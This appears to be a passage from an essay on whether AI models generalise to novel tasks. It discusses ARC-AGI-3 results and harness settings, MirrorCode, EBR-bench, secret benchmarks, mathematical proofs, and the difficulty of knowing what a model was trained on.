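GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96% of levels the model needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and what each control did. Its performance refutes the claim that reasoning models cannot learn the structure of an unfamiliar problem, at least for games with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI and says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

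The table also shows that a model's score on one test can be a poor guide to its score on another. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks are supposed to test how well a system copes with novelty, but one of the two models scored high on the first and failed almost completely on the second.

Some failures came from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's original set-up, a model lost its private reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves disappeared once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would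 have scored 48%.

The set-up can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored full marks with software adapted to its developer's system. With the standard set-up, it scored only 70.3%, behind Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2%. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers it fair to use general settings available to all users, but not software built for the benchmark. Even under this rule, a score reflects both the model and its settings.

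*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much a designer can add to an open model. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. While playing, it tested guesses in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files it could consult later. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices working together.

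A good score on these puzzles does not require broad ability, either. CompressARC, one of the prizewinners described in ARC Prize (2025), is a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, and solves 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 test set. With no other training, it would not be expected to answer a question about history. A language model's score may come from a much broader ability, but only its performance on other tasks can show that.

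### Secret games, rare languages and practice

Private puzzles may not be new to a model if the public ones are very similar. While checking Gemini 3 in 2025, ARC Prize noticed the model using the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. Its training data had evidently included a lot about the benchmark. ARC Prize could not tell whether the developer had intended this, or how much it had helped the model.

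Epoch AI tried to prevent such preparation by keeping a whole game secret. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program played random games as far as the middle and kept positions with a single best move. The model has to find that move. Epoch AI does not publish the instructions, the positions or the models' answers.

Models have improved on these puzzles, but the game, though secret, already existed, so a model may have read about it in pretraining. Practice at chess or other board games may also have taught it to look several moves ahead. The result is good evidence that skills carry over between related games, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to work that doesn't involve searching through moves.

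In MirrorCode, a model rebuilds a program without seeing its code. Epoch AI tests the effect of changing the programming language by having models rebuild each of 15 larger programs in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has much less public code. The program and the tests stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of language well. About a third of the test cases are hidden, and an attempt succeeds only if the new program gives exactly the right output on every one.

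Models did about equally well in common and rare languages, which would be hard to explain if they were reciting code from memory. They could still have remembered the original program's design and expressed it in a rare language such as Ada. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* acknowledges that models have probably seen many of the original programs, which are open-source. But models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation when checked, and failed to rebuild some that did. Memory may have helped, but it does not seem to account for most of the successes.

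Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% on the benchmark.

shash42 recommends another way to test generalisation: watching a model learn. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, a model repeatedly plays *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game with 21 objectives, and can take notes between games. It has the rulebook but has to discover the objectives.

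The first results came from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), in which three leading models did not improve over as many as 30 games. They tried few of the available decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes. A detailed strategy guide gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI took this as a sign that models were still fairly limited by what they had been trained on.

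By October the results had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it had ten games instead of two, and that other leading models gained two or three. The score in both conditions was the better of the last two games, so the longer runs did not get more chances at a lucky result. These models were learning from practice, though nobody outside the developers knows whether they had trained the models for long games or note-taking in the meantime.

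Overall scores also rose, partly because GPT-6 Astra found a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found it too. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of one trick. Finding the card was an achievement, but a player who depends on it may score highly without learning much about the rest of the game.

### Proofs of open problems

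Open problems in mathematics are an unusually strong test of novelty, because a proof can't be in the training data before it exists. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Recall of the answers cannot explain these results.

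The methods of a new proof, though, may come from the vast number of techniques and partial results that mathematicians have already published, combined in a way nobody had tried. That is still generalisation, and it fits Arora and Goyal's theory that models can become competent at combinations they have never seen. In August, Epoch AI thought that AI's mathematical insights so far were of a kind that people regularly have. The Riemann proof came later, and someone would have to study its ideas to find out whether they are also of that kind.

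Mathematics also has the advantage over most work that a computer can check a formal proof. A system with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. A reliable checker can pick out the successful attempts, which the system could not otherwise identify. A café manager deciding whether to change supplier cannot test the decision 300 times and keep the best result.

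Checking also helps in training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to grade attempts. In 2025, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models could reliably automate a field if they had enough knowledge of it and feedback that a computer can verify. The proofs show that such fields can include extremely hard problems, but not how far the ability extends to work where success takes months to judge or experts disagree about it.

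GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven these abilities can be. It solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but it scored lower than an average person is estimated to on ARC-AGI-3's public games, even with OpenAI's preferred settings. Someone predicting these results from how hard each task is for people would have expected the opposite.

### The problem of unknown training data

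All these experiments depend on knowing what a model has already been trained on, and outsiders rarely know this. Hu and colleagues started with 466 open models and could confirm that 31 had gone through reinforcement learning. Only 12 met all their conditions, which included public data for that stage. They counted a subject as unseen if it was missing from the reinforcement learning data, even though it may have appeared in pretraining or earlier fine-tuning.

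Both success and failure on a new game are hard to interpret. If a model does well, its developer may have trained it on hundreds of similar games. If it does badly, it may lack experience of such games, or it may have the relevant skill but lose track of its notes. Epoch AI therefore wants tests that are clearly unlike the training data but not hard for AI in any other way.

Open training data would solve much of the problem, because researchers could search for tasks like the one they want to test. They could also remove the examples they find, train the model again and measure the difference. However, few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and results from a small model may not apply to a leading one, as the rapid changes on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench suggest.

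Writing tasks after a model's training ends takes far fewer resources and rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised the same kind of task. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, the coding benchmarks that appeared after the training data still tested software repair, which was already part of training. To rule out such practice, a test designer also has to change the kind of task.

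Keeping a test secret prevents developers from preparing for that particular test, but it also prevents other researchers from judging how unusual the test is. The secret becomes harder to keep with each use, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to its developer's computers. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) proposes tasks that developers could see but would have little reason to prepare for. It uses five deliberately strange programming languages, such as Brainfuck and Whitespace, which have at least 1,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python. This works only until the benchmark becomes popular enough to give developers a reason to prepare for it.

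The developers of leading models are much better placed than anyone else to run these experiments, because they have both the strongest models and the training data. They could choose a test, count the similar examples in the training data and publish the count next to the score. Outsiders would then have at least a rough idea of how far the model had to generalise.
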